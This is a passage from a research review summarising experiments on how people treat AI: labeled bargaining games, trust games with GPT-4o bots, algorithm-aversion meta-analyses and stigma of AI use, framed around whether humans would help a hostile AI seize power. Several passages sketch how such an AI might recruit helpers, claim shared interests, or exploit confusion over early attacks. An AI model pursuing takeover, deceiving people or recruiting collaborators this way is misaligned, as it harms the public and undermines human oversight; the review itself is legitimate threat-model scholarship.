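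Each player's screen labeled the two opponents as Human or AI, but all the players were human, and nobody could see their own label. Any consistent difference in earnings therefore came from how people reacted to the labels. Most players seem to have believed the labels, since only about 9 percent said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI opponents were really AI.

In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labeled Human. The two sets of earnings overlapped a great deal. If both follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Human-labeled player would earn more than a randomly chosen AI-labeled one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the labels made no difference.

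The AI-labeled players were part of the final deal in 83.5 percent of rounds, against 88.2 percent for the others, but this difference accounts for only about 29 percent of the gap in earnings. The rest came from worse terms. When included in the deal, AI-labeled players made 87.3 pence on average, while Human-labeled players made 99.6 pence. AI-labeled players earned less even when all three players agreed. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same game, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of deals.

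In their opening offers, Human-labeled players facing one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the "AI". In groups where everyone had the Human label, players offered each opponent about 3.02. Players therefore offered the "AI" about 0.63 points less, with roughly half of the difference going to the other opponent and half to themselves. This compares different groups, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the label prompted about as much self-interest as favoritism. Lower offers to an AI therefore don't necessarily show loyalty to other people.

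Younger players favored humans more. Those under 30 offered human opponents 0.86 points more than AI opponents, while those aged 50 or over offered 0.47 points more. This comparison was not one of the study's planned tests, but it does not support the idea that people who grew up with digital technology will treat AI more favorably.

The earnings gap changed little over the ten rounds. If players had merely expected an AI to bargain differently, the gap should have shrunk as they learned that AI-labeled players bargained like anyone else. The label may have sustained the gap by itself, because two players who each expect the other to prefer a human can settle on a small share for the third, who has to take it or risk getting nothing. The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players had the Human label (22.3 pence) as when two had the AI label (11.7 pence), which is consistent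 with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The closest thing in the game to siding with an AI against a human was a two-player deal with the "AI" that left the other human with nothing. Human-labeled players facing one human and one "AI" leaned toward the human, making 63 percent of their 1,774 two-player deals with the human and 37 percent with the "AI". The deals with the "AI" didn't clearly earn them more.

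The penalty also appeared when the AI was supposed to be acting for a person. About half of the groups heard that AI players were independent agents, and the others heard that some players might have handed their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0 pence in the first case and 14.8 in the second. The experiment could not quite rule out a modest difference, but there was little sign that people treated an AI better when it represented someone. A person represented by an AI could therefore be treated worse because others dislike AI, much as some workers lose standing for using it. This gives some support to the idea that people would shun those who acted for a hostile AI, but it also suggests that they would penalize people who had done nothing wrong.

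### When the bots were more generous

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 975 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers gave the bots, which ran on GPT-4o, the rules of the game but no advice on how to play.

In each round a "selector" had 10 points and met two "candidates". The selector could send both of them the same question, read their answers, and either keep the points or hand them to one candidate. Points handed over tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back. Selectors were always human, but in the mixed groups five of the ten candidates were bots. The pairings changed every round, so selectors could learn how humans and bots tended to behave, but could not build a relationship with any one candidate.

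In the first study, selectors could not see which candidates were bots. The bots gave back 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. The bots also wrote replies more than twice as long and kept their promises more reliably. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95 percent of the rounds where one was available. The actual selectors missed this pattern and expected about 13 points from humans and 14 from bots, because they attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' meanness to bots.

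In the second study, some selectors saw icons that showed who was a bot. The third study repeated this with 18 rounds instead of 10. The table gives the share of rounds in which selectors made each choice, wherever Jiang and colleagues report exact figures.

| Study and period | Chose a human | Chose a bot | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, identities hidden, whole game | 45% | 41% | 14% |
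| Study 2, identities shown, first two rounds | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Study 2, identities shown, second half | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| Study 3, identities hidden, second half | 41% | 50% | 9% |

The first two rounds of Study 2 are the clearest evidence in either experiment of a preference for humans. Selectors chose humans more often, even though they expected bots to pay as much or, if anything, slightly more (13.7 points against 12.1). So at first, people seem to have been willing to give up a little money to deal with a human. By the second half of the game, selectors were clearly choosing bots more often.

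The reversal happened again in Study 3, where the share of rounds in which selectors chose a human settled at around 40 percent. Even this figure overstates how many people still favored humans. The computer drew candidates at random, so in about two rounds in nine both candidates were human, and a selector who wanted to invest had to choose a human. Study 3 also qualifies the finding that people showed no preference for bots when identities were hidden, because over the longer game selectors came to favor bots in that condition too.

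The human candidates did little to win selectors back. In the second study, they returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen so seldom. In the longer third study, their earnings fell. All of them would have gained from a better reputation for humans, but each could earn more in any one round by keeping the points. The same free-rider problem, on a larger scale, could weaken resistance to a hostile AI.

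### Why the results differ

In the bargaining game, players could not tell from the AI label how an opponent would behave, and they lost very little by favoring a human over an "AI". In Jiang and colleagues' game, the bots really were better partners, and players who chose a human gave up about 8 points on a stake of 10. Together, the experiments suggest that people start out favoring humans and keep doing so while they lose little by it, but that many stop once they can see how much they are losing.

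At the end of each round, selectors learned what both candidates had decided to give back, including the one they had turned down. Even someone who chose a human every time would have seen how much the bots were offering.

*People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, an article in Scientific American, describes an experiment that Talal Rahwan and colleagues published in 2019, in which players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them. A bot that posed as a human was better than real people at getting others to cooperate. When players knew it was a bot, they cooperated with it less than they did with humans, even after 50 rounds and even when they were told that people did better if they treated the bot as a human. One likely reason is that a player who keeps betraying a partner never finds out what steady cooperation would have earned.

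A preference for AI that people learn from experience may also be easy to lose. In six studies described in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the program of a European social psychology meeting, Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson found that the same improvement or decline in performance changed people's impressions of an AI more than their impressions of a human, because they expected machines to be more consistent. If the same is true of betrayal, an AI that attacked people could quickly lose the goodwill it had earned over years of good service. The studies covered only how well an AI did its tasks, though, not betrayal.

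### Exploiting cooperative machines

Older experiments had shown that people cheat machines more readily than they cheat each other. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who took part in 2021, with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, the first player could stop immediately, with 30 points each, or trust the second player, who could then choose 70 points each or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

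Among the Americans, 75 percent of second players repaid a human's trust, but only 34 percent repaid an AI's. Although 83 percent predicted that the AI would cooperate, many felt free to exploit it. Americans who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In Japan, 66 percent of participants repaid a human's trust and 56 percent repaid an AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also felt more guilt, averaging 2.5. So the American pattern isn't a fixed feature of human psychology. These results all predate ChatGPT, and people in both countries may now treat AI differently.

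Even if people felt no loyalty to each other, their lack of guilt toward machines could protect humanity. A collaborator who took a hostile AI's payment might see nothing wrong with not doing the work. The AI would then have to monitor its helpers or pay them only after they delivered, and either would make recruiting harder.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies comparing how people respond to humans and to artificial agents that perform equally well. The latest study was from early 2024. People were less generous toward the agents and less concerned about treating them morally, but trusted them about as much as they trusted humans. For an AI trying to recruit paid helpers, that trust would matter more than the reduced moral concern.

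### Bias against AI for what it is made of

People are reluctant to care about AI partly because of what it is made of. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments about robots described as indistinguishable from humans. Participants still treated the robots differently from humans because they believed that something made of silicon could not have consciousness or a soul. Further experiments found the same attitude even after researchers reminded people of a robot's advantages, such as a better memory.

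Ladak, Wilks and colleagues call this bias "substratism", which means giving AIs less moral weight because they are not biological. The EASP program summarizes five studies in which the team developed an eight-question scale and tested it on 2,129 people. Scores predicted whether people would put humans and animals before AIs in moral decisions. They were also linked to how threatening people found AI, but had little or no connection with other prejudices.

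Substratism should make it harder for an AI to gain supporters who would help it for its own sake. Someone who thinks a machine has no inner life is unlikely to risk prison to save it. But the bias varies from person to person, and people who lack it may be hard to identify, because their views about other groups do little to predict it. It may depend on the belief that AIs cannot be conscious, which a persuasive AI could try to change. The bias also does nothing to stop people who care only about getting money or safety from the AI.

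People may not see all AIs as one group. In four studies by Wingen, Altenmüller and Dorrough, described in the same program, American and German participants trusted a chatbot more when its political views seemed close to their own. To such people, a chatbot that shares their politics may feel more like an ally than a human political opponent does.

### Zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI

Many people think machines can gain only at humans' expense. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis examined this belief in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, which reports six studies with 39,004 people in total. They asked about autonomy, the ability to start and carry out actions independently. Most respondents thought that people lost some autonomy when a technology gained it, and this belief made them less willing to adopt the technology.

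The belief that relations between humans and AI are zero-sum seems to work partly by threatening people's sense of what makes humans special. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which people who held this belief felt the threat more strongly. They reacted by denying that the AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was better than humans, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

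These findings favor the optimists in one way. People who see AI as a zero-sum competitor may be wrong about a spreadsheet assistant, but they would be right about an AI trying to take power, so an open attack should strengthen a reaction that many people already have. Wang's result also bears on the worry, raised by Tajfel and Turner's work on low-status groups, that humans might come to accept AI systems as their rightful superiors. In these studies, a superior AI made people more defensive. It is unclear how long that defensiveness could last, since people would find it hard to keep denying an AI's competence if it were winning.

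Nyilasy and colleagues also found that aligning the technology's goals with those of its users reduced the aversion. This is useful to companies selling robot vacuum cleaners, but in a conflict it would be a weakness, because an AI looking for helpers would presumably tell each of them that it shared their interests. People who thought humans in general were losing might still believe that they personally would gain.

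### From small stakes to a real conflict

Experiments with money have an advantage over surveys, because participants pay for their choices. But selectors in these games did not betray anyone by switching to a better-paying bot. The human candidate missed out on only a few points, and the bot was not hostile to humans. So Jiang and colleagues' results do not mean that half the population would side with a hostile AI.

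The players were also anonymous, so they could not lose a friend or a job by choosing a machine. The stakes were tiny, as in the minimal-group experiments. In a real conflict, larger rewards should attract more people to the AI, but the greater harm done by helping it should also deter more people. The games don't show which effect would be stronger.

Two other sets of experiments in the EASP program are a little more relevant because they looked at how people respond when an AI behaves badly. Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht had people interact with an AI that had done something immoral. Participants chose to punish it by taking away its tokens, even though they knew it would never be aware of the punishment. This suggests people can be angry at a machine for its own actions, which should help turn them against one that attacked.

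Miazek and Bocian tested whether people excuse an unfair decision when they benefit from it. Across three experiments with 1,880 Americans, participants judged the decision-maker fairer and more moral when the decision favored them. The effect was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI, partly because participants liked it less. It would therefore be harder for an AI than for a human to win people's approval by favoring them, though some people would still approve.

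Nearly all of these results are averages, so they show little about the extremes of opinion that the pessimists' case depends on. The 18 percent gap in the bargaining game could mean that almost everyone slightly preferred humans, or that most people strongly preferred them while a minority did not care or preferred the machine. Both populations would produce the same average, but a hostile AI would find many more willing helpers in the second.

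## Does distrust of algorithms fade as AI improves?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with forecasts from simple formulas. The formulas did better, and the experts reacted with disbelief. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the idea that people distrust algorithms to this episode. Researchers in the field came to accept the idea, though no one tested it for decades.

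If people distrust machines as such, they will probably stay wary of a hostile AI's promises however capable it is, but if they only distrust machines that make mistakes, their wariness will protect them less as AI improves.

### Trust before and after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants played a university admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw their errors. Another saw the model's errors, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

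In the paid round, the model's predictions missed by 22 percentile points on average, while the participants' missed by 27. But people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to rely on their own judgment.

The result held when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which they made about twice as much error as the model. It also held when the alternative to the model was a stranger's judgment. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of practice predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its predictions.

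High expectations may be part of the reason. In the larger airline study, people with no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about six right. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about two, but after seeing the results they lost less confidence in themselves than in the model.

Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen any mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then change their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Some participants heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward it:

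weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and other people's advice a weight of 0.30. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise the guess by 9 pounds on an algorithm's advice and by 6 on other people's. Participants also gave more weight to algorithms when predicting the chart positions of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics expected participants to give more weight to people. In a later experiment, 88 percent of participants staked their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 percent still chose the algorithm's.

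The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model, or were roughly indifferent, before they saw any results. So people seem to trust algorithms a fair amount at first, at least for numerical questions, and to lose that trust when they see the algorithms make mistakes.

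Distrust also depends on the kind of mistake. In four experiments reported in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people were put off more by errors that even non-experts confidently recognize than by equally large errors that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, one of them about a large language model, people also avoided other people, in much the same way, after seeing them make a blatant mistake. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be reluctance to rely on anyone who has made an obvious mistake.

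### Two decades of experiments combined

To combine experiments that used different scales, researchers convert each result into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. Suppose two bus routes each take about half an hour, with a standard deviation of ten minutes. A two-minute difference between their averages gives a *d* of 0.2, and a passenger could ride both for weeks without noticing it. A five-minute difference gives a *d* of 0.5, and regular passengers would probably start to prefer the faster route. In the studies below, a negative *d* means people responded less favorably to AI than to a human.

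In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average *d* of −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favorable than one to an AI about 56 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for earnings in the bargaining game with people labeled as AI was 62 percent. Effects varied so much that, under their model, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20, a very strong aversion to AI, to 0.78, a strong preference for it.

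The output of their analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives separate averages by publication date and by what the researchers measured:

| Published | All results | Judgments, such as competence | Feelings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

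In the latest period people no longer judged AI less competent than humans, but they still liked it a little less and were a little less willing to use it. Most of the change came in a single step between the last two periods, with no steady decline in distrust before 2020. Only 43 of the 440 results date from before 2015. The newest studies appeared in 2023, so researchers must have run many of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They provide little evidence about how people feel after several years of daily use.

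*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), another meta-analysis, found a similar pattern. Across 287 results from 119,358 people, the average effect was −0.15, indicating aversion to AI. Acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year, which over a decade would more than offset that aversion.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 163 studies with 82,078 people. They found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise, people preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people readily use AI to forecast stock trends, but patients often want a human doctor to check them for skin cancer even when an AI is more accurate, because they feel that a medical decision should take account of their own circumstances.

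People unsurprisingly prefer an AI they believe to be better. The −0.50 also includes cases in which people thought the AI was no better than a human and may have been right to avoid it, so it doesn't measure algorithm aversion alone. The more useful finding is that some people turn down a better machine because they want to be treated as individuals. That reason could weaken as chatbots begin to remember their users and adapt to them, and the GPT-4o campaigners, at least, did not complain that the model treated them impersonally.

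The reviews disagree about robots, so it would be unwise to count on people especially disliking them. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest for robots, at −0.83, but this is based on only 13 results. Qin and colleagues found that where people preferred AI, the preference was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms.

### Why aversion shrank

AI may have improved, people may have grown used to it, or researchers may have changed how they study it.

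The evidence that better AI performance reduces distrust is fairly strong. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, average aversion was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than a human, −0.23 when it performed equally well, and −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it performed better. Li and colleagues found that describing an AI as more capable than humans raised acceptance by 0.48, more than any other feature they studied. Better performance would also explain why judgments of competence recovered more fully than feelings did. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected a model that was plainly better than they were, so better average performance may not be enough to overcome distrust while people can still see the mistakes.

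The evidence for familiarity is weaker. Logg and colleagues suggest that people accept weather forecasts from computer models because those models have been in use for decades. If familiarity with technology were the main cause, younger people should be less averse, but neither Zehnle and colleagues nor Li and colleagues found that age made a difference. Qin and colleagues found more aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These are crude comparisons between whole samples, so they don't rule out a role for familiarity. Using an algorithm also gives people more chances to see it fail, so experience could raise or lower trust.

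People may also be influenced by what others think of an algorithm. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. Changing the setting in which people met the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 compared with 0.23 for all methods together. One approach they consider promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. If that works, aversion could fall as AI spreads, even if the AI doesn't improve.

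Changes in research methods could explain part of the decline, even if attitudes stayed the same. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was twice as strong when the same participants responded to both an AI and a human (−0.38) as when each participant saw only one (−0.19). Aversion averaged −0.27 when the human was an expert and disappeared when the human was not an expert. A shift toward comparing AI with non-experts would therefore have made aversion seem to fade.

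Zehnle and colleagues also report that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. That claim needs caution because no single feature of realism made a significant difference. Average aversion was −0.25 in field settings and −0.21 elsewhere, and only 21 results came from the field. The average was −0.16 when participants were paid for good decisions and −0.22 when they weren't, a difference that could be chance. Li and colleagues found that incentives increased acceptance, but also that people accepted AI less in their behavior than in their stated attitudes.

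Li and colleagues' upward trend remained after they adjusted for incentives, study design and how capable the AI seemed in each experiment, so these factors don't explain all of it. But they could not separate the effect of better AI from that of greater familiarity, because both increased over the same years. Repeating an old experiment unchanged would be a cleaner test of whether attitudes have shifted. Müller-Trede and colleagues directly replicated one influential study and still found algorithm aversion, which they partly attribute to blatant mistakes. People seem to have lost much of their general suspicion of algorithms but still react badly to visible errors.

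### Assistants that are always wrong

More recent evidence points to the opposite danger, that people trust AI too much. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had American students answer 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts. The students then discussed five of their answers with an adviser and could change them. In the first three experiments the adviser was an AI. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, and in the "unhelpful" condition it argued for the wrong one in each of the first four conversations. In the first two experiments, the researchers warned students in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

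Whether students learned the right answer after each conversation mattered most. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the AI always argued against that answer. Among students who had received feedback, an assistant that had always been right talked 67 percent out of the correct answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

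Students' trust in the AI started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, much as it did for Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the AI once it had proved itself. In a fourth experiment that also included human advisers, students followed the AI's advice 83 percent of the time and a human's 65 percent.

This doesn't necessarily mean the students deferred to the AI because it was an AI. The instructions in the first two experiments didn't specify what the adviser was. In the third, some students saw only a one-line hint labeled as coming from an AI assistant. On the last question, the hints persuaded 17 percent and conversations persuaded 42 percent, so the AI's arguments seem to have mattered more than its label. The participants were also undergraduates working on puzzles with little at stake.

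### Relying on an AI and siding with it

A person could trust an AI's arithmetic completely and still refuse to help it against their neighbors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose the forecasts they thought would earn them more, and Logg and colleagues' participants used advice to make better guesses. Neither the AI nor the statistical model had interests that conflicted with other people's, so participants didn't have to take sides. People can also use a chatbot every day while being angry at the company that makes it.

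Less aversion therefore removes one obstacle for people already tempted to collaborate, because they would be more likely to believe the AI's assurances, but it doesn't create sympathizers. Even people who are tempted may trust an AI's ability without trusting its good faith, and the experiments on forecasts and advice almost all concern ability. Someone who thinks an AI is brilliant may fear it more for that reason, or may expect it to win and want to be on its side.

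People who trust AI too much are more likely to help a hostile one unknowingly than to defect to it, so heavy reliance on AI is a poor guide to how many would knowingly change sides.

The aversion that remains is also strongest in situations that resemble a takeover. Li and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept an AI that carries out decisions than one that only advises (a difference of 0.34). Acceptance was also lower when a task involved moral judgment. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion averaged −0.28 for highly autonomous AI and only −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. An AI trying to take power would be acting on its own in matters of great moral importance, so the small average for recent studies may understate how much distrust it would meet.

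People in important posts may also respond differently from the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This habit is a disadvantage in peacetime, but it might make such people harder for a hostile AI to mislead. They would presumably be just as slow to accept a colleague's warning about the AI.

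### Would distrust return after a betrayal?

Trust in AI can fall quickly. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students received feedback after every conversation. When the unhelpful assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56 percent of the time in the first conversation and 35 percent by the fourth. An openly hostile AI would do far worse things than give a wrong answer about physics, and everyone would recognize them. Müller-Trede and colleagues' results suggest that such obvious failures damage trust the most.

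A betrayal should also hurt more than an error. Li and colleagues cite Vanneste and Puranam (2024), who found that people feel more "betrayal aversion" when they see an AI as an agent rather than a tool. Betrayal aversion is a reluctance to risk being let down by someone you trusted, beyond the reluctance to risk the loss itself. As AI systems act more independently, people may feel betrayed by them more readily.

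But people would have to recognize the betrayal as deliberate. Jones and colleagues asked students whether the assistant's false statements were honest mistakes or the result of instructions to mislead. On a seven-point scale, students who had received feedback and dealt with the unhelpful assistant rated mistakes at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9. They knew the assistant was unreliable but could not tell why. An AI in the early stages of a takeover might benefit from the same confusion, since people who blamed the first incidents on a fault might wait for a repair. None of these experiments tested whether distrust would spread from the AI that attacked to other systems, and people who relied on a different assistant might see no reason to give it up.

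Distrust would probably not return in everyone. In the third experiment, about one student in five abandoned a correct answer for the assistant's, even though they had just seen it get all four earlier questions wrong. In the first experiment, where the students were unsure about the last question, the figure was 61 percent. A person deciding whether to accept a hostile AI's terms would probably be unsure too.

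## Does stigma reduce collaboration or hide it?

Some people would still believe a hostile AI's promises, and fear of what others would think might be all that kept them from helping it. Stigma could stop them, or it could just lead them to hide their help. Nobody has studied the stigma of helping a hostile AI. The nearest evidence is about the much milder disapproval people already face for using AI at work.

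### What people lose by using AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or ordinary dashboard software for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

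Their fears were justified. In another experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, a coworker or no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

But the penalty depended on the job and on who was judging. In an experiment with 1,006 people, it vanished when the job was digital and suited to AI. When 1,718 people played managers choosing whom to hire, those who didn't use AI tended to avoid candidates who did, but frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. So if support for handing control to AI is as common in circles close to the AI companies as Williams believes, people there could lose standing with the public but keep it among their friends.

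People who admit to using AI are also trusted less. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), not every kind of disclosure reduced news readers' trust.

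Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers the same computer code with different accounts of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower.

Most of this disapproval is about laziness or lack of skill, which is very different from treason. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research on disapproval that is a little closer to an accusation of disloyalty. People drew much more criticism for using AI for social tasks than for using it to write code or organize schedules, partly because they seemed to care less about the task and what it stood for.

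### Insults for machines and their friends

In 2025 "clanker", a science-fiction insult for robots, became popular. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces it at least as far back as a 1965 story by Fred Saberhagen. By the time it appeared in Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025), posts about clankers had drawn hundreds of millions of views on TikTok and Instagram. The magazine Prospect lists related insults such as "wireback" and "tinskin", and says that most social media messages using "clanker" express a fear of losing jobs to AI.

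Axios' *Clankers* (2025) argues that "clanker" is derogatory but not really a slur, because a slur disparages people for something like their race or religion. The distinction matters here because insulting a chatbot doesn't lower any person's standing. Some of the slang, such as "cogsucker" for someone thought too fond of AI, targets people. But much of it is joking, and people who enjoy jokes about robots won't necessarily shun a friend who helps one.

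### Judging one's own side

Knowingly collaborating would be far worse than using a chatbot, and people may be especially hard on offenders from their own side. In what psychologists call the black sheep effect, people judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who behaves just as badly. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) describes the original 1988 experiment, in which Belgian participants rated an unlikable Belgian lower than an unlikable North African, and a likable Belgian higher than a likable North African. The usual explanation is that people condemn the bad member so they can stop counting them as one of the group, which protects their good opinion of everyone else in it.

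*The black sheep effect*, a paper about robots, mentions an experiment closer to treason. Travaglino and colleagues asked people to judge someone who had defected to a rival team. Participants rated defectors from their own side significantly lower than defectors from the other side.

The tendency to judge wrongdoers in one's own group more harshly than outsiders may be much weaker than textbooks suggest. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that many of the earlier studies were small. They ran six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States and found no difference in harshness (*d* = −0.01). In one, Americans read about a fight at the 2016 Olympics started by either American or Australian basketball fans, and they were no harder on the Americans. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup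 Deviants*, found that 52 students rated an unfair teammate more harshly than an unfair outsider but didn't retaliate more against the teammate.

However, deterrence doesn't depend on the black sheep effect. To be deterred from helping a hostile AI, someone only has to fear that other people will condemn them, even if those people would condemn the AI more.

### Giving it up or covering it up

People who expect to lose trust for using AI can stop using it, admit to it or hide it. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, people whose AI use comes out later lose even more trust than people who admit to it. As an invented example, if admitting to AI use lowers trust by 20 points and getting caught lowers it by 50, someone who cares only about trust will hide their use when they think the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent.

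If the stigma doubles, a collaborator loses 40 points by owning up and 100 by getting caught. Hiding is still better than owning up when the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent. Stopping becomes more attractive, but not by much for someone who is good at hiding. If their chance of getting caught is 5 percent, the expected loss from carrying on rises only from 2.5 points to 5. So harsher stigma mainly deters people who think others will find out.

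Students seem to hide their AI use. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 university students. About 60 percent said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. The radio station KQED notes that students might be understating their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, undergraduates who were asked to explain the gap mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. Their answers were partly guesses about other people, but they fit the idea that students understate their own use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agrees that employees might instead exaggerate their use if their bosses want them to use AI.

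The best evidence that stigma also changes behavior comes from a field experiment. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would later help decide which of them got more work at double the pay. The specialist would see how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

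Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5 percent of the time when nobody could see their reliance on it. When the specialist could see it, they switched 26.2 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They switched less often even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy at the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong records didn't help.

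A mild stigma made people use AI less, even when it would have earned them a better score. But their reliance on the AI fell by only about a seventh, and only when someone was watching. A person secretly helping a hostile AI would be more like the workers whose choices nobody could see, although treason would carry a far heavier stigma than following a computer's advice.

### How stigma produces silence

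The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of why people hide what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he set out to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

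In Kuran's model, everyone has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public one. People choose what to say in public by weighing reputation against integrity. Each side rewards its open supporters, and the rewards grow as the side gets larger, but people dislike saying things they don't believe. They ignore the effect of their words on who wins, since one voice among millions changes almost nothing. When reputation outweighs integrity, people express a preference they don't hold, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

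A simplified version shows what stigma does. Let *x* be how strongly someone privately supports a cause, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people they expect to support it openly. Speaking up for the cause is worth *S* + *x* to them, and publicly opposing it is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). They speak up when

S > 1 − x

Someone with *x* = 0.8 will speak up once they expect more than 20 percent of people to do the same. Now add a stigma that costs open supporters an amount *p*. The condition becomes

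S > 1 − x + p/2

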